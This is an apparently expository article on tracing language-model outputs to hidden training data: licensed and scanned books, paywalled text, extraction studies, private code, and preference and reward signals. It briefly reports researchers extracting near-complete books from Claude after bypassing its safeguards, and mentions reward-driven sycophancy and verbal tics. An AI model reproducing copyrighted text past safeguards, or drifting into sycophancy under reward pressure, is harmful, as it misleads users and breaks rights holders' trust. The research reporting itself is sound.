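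Datamodels can go wrong in a similar way because the formula given earlier adds up the contributions of the listed items and has no constant term. With the hidden data always present, models trained on A, on B and on both would score 9, 9 and 10. A least-squares fit without a constant gives A and B about 6.3 each. With a constant, the fit is exact, with 8 for the constant and 1 for each source. A constant is easy to add, but only the developer can run the training needed to find its value.

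### Counts that rise together

For methods that correlate counts with behavior, the equivalent error is what statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose a model's accuracy on questions about a person depends on how often the person appears in two bodies of text:

$$\text{accuracy} = a + 0.02\,P + 0.10\,H + e$$

$P$ measures mentions in the public corpus and $H$ mentions in the hidden data, on a scale where one unit is a tenfold increase. The constant $a$ is a starting level, and $e$ covers everything else. Ten times as many public mentions add 2 percentage points to accuracy, and ten times as many hidden mentions add 10. People who are famous in one body of text tend to be famous in the other, so suppose that

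$$H = c + 0.7\,P + u$$

where $c$ is another constant and $u$ is the part of $H$ that has nothing to do with $P$. An outsider who cannot see $H$ has to fit accuracy to $P$ alone. Putting the second equation into the first shows what the fit will find:

$$\text{accuracy} = (a + 0.10\,c) + (0.02 + 0.10 \times 0.7)\,P + (e + 0.10\,u)$$

The fitted effect of public text is 0.09, which is 4.5 times its true effect of 0.02. The other 0.07 comes from the hidden data. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise but no closer to the true effect. If hidden and public counts were unrelated, the bias would disappear. The bias could also be negative, for instance if publishers kept the subjects they license most heavily off the open web. If the slope were −0.2 instead of 0.7, public text would seem to have no effect.

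Outsiders can't measure this slope for a closed-data model. There is some evidence that things that get more attention in one source also tend to get more in very different sources. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's training data and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. The average rank correlation was about 0.76.

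That correlation is probably too high for a typical set of names. For each type, Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 names and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, and the contrast between these two groups accounts for much of the correlation. The correlation averaged 0.41 within the most-mentioned group and 0.10 within the least-mentioned group. The bias is therefore likely to be largest in studies that compare famous names with obscure ones. Among obscure names, a public count may predict the hidden one very poorly.

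A count of zero in a public corpus is also hard to interpret. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) sort a model's answers by whether the relevant facts were in its training data, and treat a correct answer about an absent fact as possible generalization. They could do this because they studied OLMo 2, whose data is public. The 32-billion-parameter version answered 80 to 83 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the facts were in the training data, and about 44 percent when the questions concerned later events. (The gap is probably exaggerated, because they kept only the later questions that the models had failed in an open-ended form.) When a closed-data model gives a correct answer that has no public match, it may have generalized or learned the fact from a hidden document, and searching the proxy corpus again cannot show which.

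### Removing a public copy from a surrogate

Retraining is a direct experiment, but it can still identify the wrong source. An outsider trains a surrogate model on the proxy corpus, removes a document, trains again and compares the two models. The result is valid for the surrogate, but the target model may have learned the same thing from another source.

In an invented example, a passage has one public copy and one hidden copy. The surrogate, which trains only on public text, answers a question about the passage correctly 80 percent of the time with the public copy and 10 percent without it, which suggests that the public copy adds 70 points. The target, which trained on both copies, is right 85 percent of the time. Without the public copy, it would still have trained on the hidden one and would be right 82 percent of the time, so the public copy adds only 3 points to the target's accuracy.

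If the developer removed only the hidden copy, the target's score would fall by 5 points, to about 80 percent. Removing both copies would lower it by 75 points, so the hidden copy alone is not the real cause. The Shapley rule would give 36.5 points to the public copy and 38.5 to the hidden one. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it poorly predicts the effect of removing either copy alone. The surrogates that Zhang and colleagues tested were trained on the target's own dataset, so this problem could not arise in their experiments.

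Repetition makes attribution less accurate even when every training document is available. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, and varied the number of differently worded documents that taught each fact. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured the fraction of those documents that each attribution method ranked in its top $N$. For TRAK, that fraction fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. For EK-FAC, the method that Grosse and colleagues used, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

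### Finding the fact and moving the model

In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested whether resemblance is a good guide to cause, that is, whether the passages that state a fact are also the ones that most affect a model's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two passes over the English part of C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, so they had all of its training data. They then used several methods to find passages for 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

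The researchers judged the top ten passages for each fact in two ways. To see whether a method had found the fact, they measured how often at least one of the ten passages stated it. They also used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score across facts, giving 1 point if the first passage states the fact, 1/2 if the fact first appears in the second passage, and so on. To see whether the passages affected the model, they gave the finished model a single training step on each one and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They ran the same tests on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, where labels show which sentences state which facts.

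| Text searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact in top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Labeled sentences that state the fact | not applicable | not applicable | 0.52% |
| C4 passages | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| C4 passages | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

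BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, but the text TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect on the model. Even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the text TrackStar retrieved. Chang and colleagues also found that TrackStar retrieved text stating the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's much larger models.

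This is good evidence that a match is not the same as a cause, but it is less direct than it looks. The single training step measures the effect of adding a passage to a finished model, so it has the same limit as an influence score. The model had already trained on all of C4 twice. If it learned a fact from a passage early on, another step on that passage may have only a small effect, even though the passage was the original source.

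TrackStar often selects passages that share a name with a fact but don't state it, which matters to anyone working with a proxy corpus. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top-ranked passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which at least makes Dutch a sensible guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a biography of a California professor named Alemayehu Mariam. For the city where Cadillac began, it was a notice for a podcast about comics. Among facts that occur between 100 and 1,000 times in C4, close to 40 percent of the selected passages stated the fact, and another 40 percent shared at least part of a name with it. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

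All of these passages came from a search of the model's entire training data. Lists full of near misses are normal even when no source is missing, so a researcher who gets such a list from a proxy corpus can't take it as a sign that the source is missing.

Later work suggests that some of the mismatch came from flaws in the gradient methods. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the invented documents were the only possible source of the answers, so a method that ranked them low was wrong. Most gradient methods did badly, while BM25 did well throughout. The distinctive names in the documents helped BM25. Adding irrelevant documents that copied the format of the questions reduced TRAK's success almost to zero.

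Yu and colleagues blame averaging over a document's tokens, because only a few tokens state the fact and the others outweigh them. In one case, removing the factor $1 - p$ from the gradients moved a correct document from 582nd out of 1,000 to first. They found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents when they removed that factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens.

The comparison is not settled. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 beats influence functions on some earlier benchmarks and loses on others, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the real effects of reweighting or filtering data. Still, it now seems less likely that gradient methods pass over passages that state facts only because other text matters more.

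The size of the index also affects attribution results. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK about 300 competing sentences per fact, as earlier studies had done, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401. When they gave it all 19.6 million sentences, the score was 0.001. A small set of candidates makes attribution look easy and can also predetermine the result.

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) provide a real case in *Small edits, large models*. They studied the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a volunteer group that includes Gnauck and whose members have made 125 edits about animal welfare. They ran TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B with only 72 candidates. Half were sections the group had edited, and half were other sections of the same articles, on subjects such as a company's history or store locations. Edited sections made up 68 percent of the top five results for questions about animal welfare, compared with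 the 50 percent expected by chance, and 52 percent for other questions about the same companies and people. The researchers conclude that the edits shape how language models handle animal welfare.

Their results don't support that conclusion for Llama 3.1. Almost any text about animal welfare would probably outrank a section on store locations, and the candidates included no news reports, company statements or campaign pages about it. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge the lack of topic-matched text as a limitation. Meta has not published Llama 3.1's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included the edited versions. In a separate experiment, a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on the group's edits was 32 percent better at predicting text about animal welfare than one fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. This shows that a model can learn from the edits, but not how much of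 Llama 3.1's behavior is due to them.

### When a public text can stand in for a hidden one

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched one million web documents from a proxy corpus because the real pretraining data of the models they studied is not publicly known. For widely known facts, one can reasonably defend such a substitution on the grounds that hidden data matters little if it resembles public data. If thousands of pages state a fact, a corpus that lacks the page the model learned it from will still contain many others that state it.

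In the two-weight example, a public text with the gradient (0.88, 0.32) would be a stand-in. It would score 0.99, the same as the hidden item after rounding, and a researcher who found it would describe the content behind the answer correctly but name the wrong document as its source. Public item A, which scores 0.69, is not a stand-in because its gradient points toward somewhat different content. But the two cases look alike to a researcher who lacks the hidden item, because A tops the list when no stand-in exists and the researcher does not know that a real source would have scored 0.99.

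A proxy corpus can resemble the real training data overall and still contain no stand-in for the source of a particular behavior. For example, it might closely match 95 percent of the real data while the source lies in the other 5 percent. The risk is greatest for rare facts, recent documents and behavior that comes from preference data.

Whether a text can stand in for the missing source also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A review that gives away the ending of a crime novel is as good as the novel for explaining how a model can name the murderer. But the review cannot explain how the model recites a paragraph from the third chapter, or show how many times the developer trained the model on the novel.

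For some purposes, it is enough to find the right content in the wrong document. Li and colleagues count a paraphrase of the source as a correct result, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out what information supports an answer, or what kinds of text teach a model to give medical advice. A paraphrase isn't enough to decide whether a publisher is owed money or whether the developer had permission to use a document. It is also a poor basis for changing the model. A developer who deleted the public text and trained again would probably get the same answer, because the missing source would still be in the training data.

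## Licensed books, licensed news and private code

To get human-written text that is not on the open web, developers mainly license it from publishers, buy and scan printed books, keep what users type into their products, and buy datasets from other companies. Contracts and court records can show that a developer has such text, but it takes other evidence to show that the text affects what a model writes.

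### Licenses, scanned books and user data

A news license can let a developer train a model on the publisher's articles, let a finished chatbot look up and quote them while answering a question, or both. Only training puts hidden data into the model's weights.

According to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*, the deals of 2025 typically allow training, often on paywalled articles. Yet several that it lists seem mainly intended for answering users' questions. The French developer Mistral gave its chatbot access to the 2,300 stories that the news agency AFP produces each day. The Washington Post's deal lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotes and links, with no mention of training. A signed license is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on a publisher's archive. If a chatbot with live access quotes yesterday's article, the source is not in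 any training corpus, public or private.

Publishers are still signing deals with AI companies and suing them. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Amazon has talked with publishers about a marketplace where they could sell content to AI companies, and Microsoft has already launched one, according to Geo News' *Amazon to launch marketplace for media sites to sell content*. Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026), which summarizes a Publishers Weekly article, reports at least 15 lawsuits against AI companies by authors and roughly 10 by publishers. These suits help with attribution because court papers sometimes reveal sources that companies leave out of their public summaries.

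The best example is Bartz v. Anthropic, which three authors brought. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use*, issued in June 2025, describes how Anthropic built a library of "all the books in the world". The company downloaded copyrighted books from pirate sites, and it also bought printed books, tore off the bindings and scanned every page into searchable files. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* puts the pirated books at more than seven million and the scanned ones in the millions. The judge ruled that training on books and scanning purchased copies were fair use, but he did not excuse the piracy, and the parties later settled.

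The court also treated the library and the training as separate uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the judge agreed with the authors' argument that Anthropic first copied books to build the library and then trained particular models on subsets of it. Anthropic kept some copies even after deciding never to train on them, according to Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. Showing that Anthropic owned a scan of a book therefore doesn't prove that any version of Claude trained on it.

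Some of the purchased books were also among the pirated ones, so an outsider could in principle search a pirated copy with nearly the same text as the scan. Printed books that nobody had digitized before have no such copy, and bulk scanning probably includes many of them.

Like Anthropic, Apple scanned books to train AI, in a project called Project Borders, according to court papers described in The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026). In January 2026 the book distributor Ingram wrote to its client publishers that AI companies were increasingly buying print books to scan. Litopia's *Daily Book News* (2026) reports that Ingram offered publishers a form to exclude their books from such sales, but admitted that it could not always identify the buyers. A publisher may therefore not know that a developer has scanned its books. The total is also uncertain,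 and a bookseller who spoke to Pedersen (2026) for *AI companies are destroying more books than you think, says bookseller* thinks people underestimate it.

Private code mostly gets into training data in other ways. The coding sessions that OpenAI and Anthropic train on can include files from a private repository, which holds a software project's source files. The third-party datasets mentioned in the two companies' public summaries could also include private repositories that their owners sold, but the summaries are too vague to tell.

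### Do OpenAI's models recognize paywalled books?

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) looked for signs that OpenAI had trained on books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher with no agreement to license its books to OpenAI. O'Reilly Media offers a free preview of every book, consisting of the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four. The researchers treated the rest of each book as non-public.

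The researchers split 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words. For each paragraph, another company's model wrote three paraphrases, and OpenAI's model had to pick the original from the four versions. They repeated each question in all 24 possible orders, in case a model favored the first or last answer. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

A capable model can beat that without having seen the book, because human prose differs from a model's paraphrase. The researchers therefore compared books published before a model's training cutoff with later books, which it should not have seen. They reported the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen earlier book scores higher than a randomly chosen later one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

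| Model | Training cutoff | Correct answers on later books | AUROC for paywalled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 31% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 57% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 78% | 0.82 |

The result for GPT-4o suggests that the model had seen many of the earlier books, but this result depends on very few later ones. The analysis used 19 books from before the cutoff and 5 from after it, which gives 95 possible pairs. A score of 0.82 means that the earlier book ranked higher in about 78 of them. One unusual later book could change the ranking in 19 pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for the score runs from 0.60 to 0.96.

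GPT-4o scored lower on the free previews, at 0.64, but Rosenblat and colleagues advise against treating the gap as evidence that OpenAI had a copy from behind the paywall. Previews consist largely of chapter introductions, which are written differently from the rest of a book, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared passages matched for style and position.

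They also have an interest in the outcome. Tim O'Reilly is the chief executive of O'Reilly Media, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. They disclose both facts and report several results that weaken their case. Even so, it would be very useful for researchers with no stake in licensing to repeat the study with more books.

Membership tests like this one may also be unreliable in general. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, compared several of them on snippets from 100 books. Four older methods scored between 50.4 and 63.3, where 50 is chance, and their new method scored 78.4. On a harder set of Wikipedia articles, which limits differences caused by the passage of time, the older methods scored between 44.5 and 50.6, and the new one scored 60.6. Good scores on the books may therefore partly reflect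 differences between newer and older books.

The O'Reilly study also splits its books by date. It argues that a change in topics or vocabulary should matter less because its test compares each paragraph only with paraphrases of itself. It also notes that GPT-4o mini has the same cutoff as GPT-4o and shows almost no recognition. Both points strengthen the study's case, but a smaller model may memorize less of its training data.

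The study is moderate evidence that GPT-4o trained on some paywalled O'Reilly text. It cannot show which copy GPT-4o trained on, since the pirate library LibGen had all the tested books, and quotations on the web or in users' questions could also have contributed. The test also covers only whether GPT-4o recognizes paragraphs, so it doesn't show that the books changed how the model answers programming questions.

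### Whole books from production models

A long copied passage is stronger evidence that a model was trained on a book than a high score on a multiple-choice test, because the model is very unlikely to produce the passage by chance. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

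Researchers recovered 95.8 percent of the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Claude also produced nearly all of three other books, two of them in the public domain. According to Loeb & Loeb's summary of *Bartz*, the court had seen no evidence that Claude could give users infringing copies. The researchers extracted the books from Claude only after bypassing its safeguards.

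Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less, even though the researchers mainly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorized well. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that the same model memorized far less of other books, with rates of 0.37 percent for *Drown* and 0.00 percent for *Fantastic Voyage*.

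A low rate does not show that a book was missing from the training data, partly because post-training can hide what a model has memorized. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book a model could reproduce in matching runs of five or more words. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B reproduced 92 percent, and the post-trained version reproduced between 10.5 and 24.5 percent. Further fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent, so the text was still in the weights after post-training.

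The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested them on 81 copyrighted books. The models reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. These percentages include many short matches. When the fine-tuning text came from a different author, about three-quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine words, and 5.6 percent were in runs of 50 or more. Some books were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of 50 words or more.

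They then asked whether the web could be the source, which is the question a proxy corpus is supposed to answer. They searched two large corpora made from Common Crawl for the 50 longest passages from each book. One corpus had 3.71 trillion tokens. The other, used for Olmo 3, had 4.51 trillion, the same size as the web portion of the Dolma 3 mix.

With exact matching, about 61 percent of all passages, and about 90 percent of those longer than 150 words, were in neither corpus. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13 percent of the longest passages were missing. Most of the long passages were therefore on the web, but the exact search had missed them because of details such as the style of a quotation mark. A researcher who used only exact matching would have greatly overestimated the amount of hidden data.

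The remaining 13 percent is harder to explain by web text. All but one of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, which Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues call "strong circumstantial evidence" that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. That seems reasonable, though some of the missing passages could be on web pages that the builders of the two corpora searched filtered out but other developers kept. Books with more ratings on Goodreads were also memorized better, with a correlation of 0.70, so exposure on the web probably contributed too.

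The three models memorized nearly the same books to a similar degree, with correlations of at least 0.90. This suggests that their developers used overlapping sources. It doesn't show whether the copies were licensed, because a novel's text is the same whether a developer licensed, bought or pirated it.

### What a review could have taught the model

Suppose a developer licenses a novel and trains a model on all of it. A user types the first sentence of chapter twelve, and the model continues the passage correctly for 150 words. A web search finds no copy of the chapter, only a newspaper review that quotes two lines from it, 24 words in all. Both lines appear in the model's continuation. A tool like OLMoTrace would highlight them and link to the review.

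The review could have taught the model those 24 words, the characters' names and what happens in the scene. It could also have taught the model that the lines come from this novel and that the critic admired them.

It could not have taught the model the other 126 words. Imagine that reviews and interviews had made the model so familiar with the author's style that it could guess each next word correctly 90 percent of the time, which is far better than anyone could expect for unseen fiction. The probability of getting all 126 words right would be

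$$0.9^{126} \approx 0.0000017$$

or about 1 in 580,000. With a more modest 50 percent chance for each word, it would be about 1 in $10^{38}$. This is the reasoning behind the 100-word minimum that Ahmed and colleagues used.

The calculation rules out the review as the only source, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from the licensed copy. A fan site might have posted the chapter, or the developer might have had a pirated copy. Dozens of reviews could each have quoted a different part of the page. The passage might also be older than the novel. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) points out that a book absent from the training data can quote text that is present. If the 126 words were a psalm that a character recites, the model would not need to have seen the novel.

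The conclusion depends on how much of the output does not appear in the review. If the model had written only 30 words and the review contained 24 of them, the review would be a plausible source.

### Models trained with and without copyrighted text

Chatbots rarely recite long passages of training text in normal use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) checked the outputs of three open models against their complete training corpora. The longest copied run averaged 25 to 32 tokens when the prompts were the openings of training documents, and 13 to 18 when they were ordinary sentences. Extraction therefore shows what a model has stored, but reveals little about how books and newspapers affect its everyday answers. Training models with and without those texts would measure that effect directly.

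The Mímir project tested how copyrighted material affects Norwegian language models. Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence for a plan to pay authors, and the National Library of Norway could supply almost every book in Norwegian and most newspapers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes two datasets, a base dataset of 40 billion words without the publishers' copyrighted material and an extended dataset of 82 billion words with it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each. They also trained two "warm" models, which started from the weights of Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English.

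They tested all four on 28 tasks, which they grouped into nine skills. In the table, 1 is the best rank.

| Skill | Base | Extended | Base, warm | Extended, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| World knowledge | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Norwegian language | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
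| Summarization | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variation and readability | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Among the models trained from scratch, the extended one did better on every skill. Between the warm models, the copyrighted text helped with some skills and not others, and the overall difference was very small. (The paper's own discussion names the opposite warm model as the better one for fairness and for Norwegian language, so those two rows deserve some caution.)

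De la Rosa and colleagues also took the base model and trained it further on different parts of the copyrighted collection, with these average changes in its scores:

| Text | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Extended dataset, trained from scratch | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
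| Fiction books | −1.40% |

Fiction lowered the average score but made the model's writing more varied. The tests didn't cover creative writing or plot comprehension, where fiction might help, and the researchers call for such tests.

The gains probably overstate the value of copyrighted text itself. The extended dataset has 42 billion more words than the base dataset, but only about 26 billion come from the publishers' books and newspapers. Much of the rest is text in other languages, which the team added to keep the balance between languages the same. All four main models trained for the same number of steps, so the base model went through its data about three times and the extended model about twice. Except for the extended model, the models in the second table also trained for 10,000 more steps than the base model they were compared with. This extra training may explain some of their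 improvement, and it makes the drop for fiction more striking.

The researchers give two possible explanations for the small difference between the warm models. Mistral 7B may have already trained on so much text that more made little difference, or its undisclosed training data may have already contained similar material that substituted for the Norwegian books. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody outside Mistral can inspect that data. The difference between the base and extended models also shrank after fine-tuning on about 5,000 written instructions.

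Some rights holders objected to the release of the base models, so the team later removed about 1 billion words of newspapers from the base dataset and trained new models. The new models performed about as well as the originals. Removing a few percent of a corpus can evidently leave average scores almost unchanged, although a model might still lose facts that only those newspapers reported.

More recently, *Stacked from One* (2026) compared models that continued training with and without Books3, a collection of English books. The models without it had higher perplexity, meaning they were worse at predicting text. The paper suggests that books help because professional authors write clearly and in an organized way, but it does not test this. The length of books could also explain the result, since the work is about extending the amount of text a model can handle at once.

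These experiments make it likely that copyrighted text improves small models, but they are a poor guide to how much it improves a leading one. Publishers' material made up almost a third of Mímir's extended dataset. The books in that collection average about 37,000 words. If the seven million pirated books in Bartz averaged the same length, they would come to roughly 340 billion tokens, or about 3 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set that included each book once.

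### Private code and public look-alikes

There is much less evidence that private code affects models than there is for books. Code is also harder to attribute, because many programmers write functions that do the same things, such as reading a settings file or retrying a failed download. If a model learned such a function from a company's private repository, a search of public code would almost certainly find something similar.

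Renaming adds to the problem. A model that adapts code to a user's project will often change the identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions. Suppose a private file contains this line, which adds up the cost of a shopping cart:

`total = sum(item.price * item.qty for item in cart)`

The model writes the same calculation with the user's own names:

`amount = sum(line.price * line.qty for line in order)`

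The two lines have the same structure, but the longest pieces they share are fragments like `.price * ` and `.qty for `. Any large collection of code contains many copies of these, so they can't identify the source.

Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, measured how well search tools can trace code after its names have been changed. They cut fragments of various lengths from files in an open collection of public code. To imitate a model's renaming, they gave each longer word that occurred more than twice in a fragment a 20 percent chance of being replaced throughout by a random string. The tools then had to find the original among 100,000 snippets.

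They compared OLMoTrace, which relies on exact runs of text, with their own hybrid method. The hybrid first uses a small model to find 100 snippets that resemble the fragment overall, then ranks them by how many short pieces of code they share with the fragment, whether or not those pieces are adjacent. The table gives each tool's mean reciprocal rank as a percentage.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
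|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 53.4% | 95.4% |
| 240 tokens | 59.1% | 98.2% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments, which often contain no renamed word. At 60 tokens, or about six lines of code, it was 45.3 points behind. A fragment of that length averages about 16 identifiers, and each renamed one interrupts the match. The remaining matches are short runs that many files share, so the true source is often not at the top of the list.

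The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace, because its fragments always went through the renaming procedure, while only half of the hybrid's did. This probably explains little of the gap, since the hybrid's average score fell only from 72.6 to 68.6 percent when the researchers raised the chance of replacing each word from 10 to 60 percent. A bigger limitation is that OLMoTrace was tested only on renamed code, so its scores don't show how much the renaming lowered them.

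Better search can't trace a model's output to private code, because that code is not in the index. It may even make a wrong attribution more convincing, because a tool that can match code despite renamed identifiers will also be better at finding a public function with the same structure as the private one. Gurioli and colleagues state that their approach works only if the training data is accessible.

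A careful reader could still reject some look-alikes. When the hybrid method returned the wrong snippet, a model rated its similarity to the fragment on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.3 for the shortest fragments and 2.6 for the longest, so most of the wrong answers were not very close. But the method searched only 100,000 snippets. Public code collections contain billions of files, so closer look-alikes are likely there.

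The details of the code can also help identify its source. A public function that retries a failed download could explain why a model writes a loop that waits longer after each attempt, but not why the loop stops after exactly 11 attempts and then calls a company's internal logging service by name. Those details would have to come from somewhere else, such as the company's private repository or a forum post by one of its programmers.

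## Human preference data and reward signals

A researcher who obtained a licensed book or a private repository could add it to a search and find the passage a model had learned from. This is not possible for much of post-training, where the model learns from a rater's choice or a program's score. A document search cannot find the cause in these cases because it returns only texts, and the cause is a judgment about a text.

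### How a judgment changes a model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers. As Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explain, it treats the change in an answer's probability since the start of this stage as a kind of reward. Training tries to make the chosen answer's reward larger than the rejected one's, which means reducing this loss:

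$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The model gives an answer the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ before this stage and $\pi_\theta$ during it. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A smaller $\beta$ lets $\pi_\theta$ move further from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

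Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a paper, and the model could write either of these:

- A: This study delves into the effect of sleep on memory.
- B: This study examines the effect of sleep on memory.

A rater prefers A to B. The model initially gives A a probability of 2 percent and B 8 percent. Neither has changed yet, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If training then moves both answers to 4 percent, A's probability has doubled and B's has halved. With $\beta$ set to 1, the expression in brackets is now $\ln 4$, and the loss is about 0.22.

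If the rater had preferred B, the first training step would have pushed the model in exactly the opposite direction. The two sentences would be the same either way, and searching a public corpus for them would return the same results.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that how well DPO works depends most on the quality of the chosen answers and less on the quality of the rejected ones. A model can therefore learn from the chosen answers much as it would from other good writing. But readers can't tell from the wording of those answers which features the raters were rewarding.

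In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and the score for each one may combine several reward signals, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If training with that penalty reached its optimum, the probability of an answer $y$ with reward $r(y)$ would be

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

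where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. An answer that had no chance of appearing before would still have none, but a rare one can become common. Imagine that a certain metaphor appears in one answer out of 1,000 and earns a bonus of 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and it ends up in about 13 percent of answers. Public text may well have taught the model the metaphor, but the factor of 148 comes entirely from the reward.

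In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same 2-billion-parameter chat model in 60 separate runs, using the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Zhong used two wordings of the question that asked for a reward, with 30 runs each. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and another produced "hyphenated word salad". Runs with the same wording differed only in the answers the model happened to write and the scores it gave them, so the prompts can't explain why the resulting models differed so much. Zhong calls this a toy project, and training may change a model that small unusually easily.

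### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is an unusually detailed account of how a reward changed a commercial model. After complaints that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar, the company checked the model for verbal tics. It found that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. The increase didn't seem alarming at first, but the creatures became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

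Many of the mentions of "goblin" appeared in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per answer as other responses.

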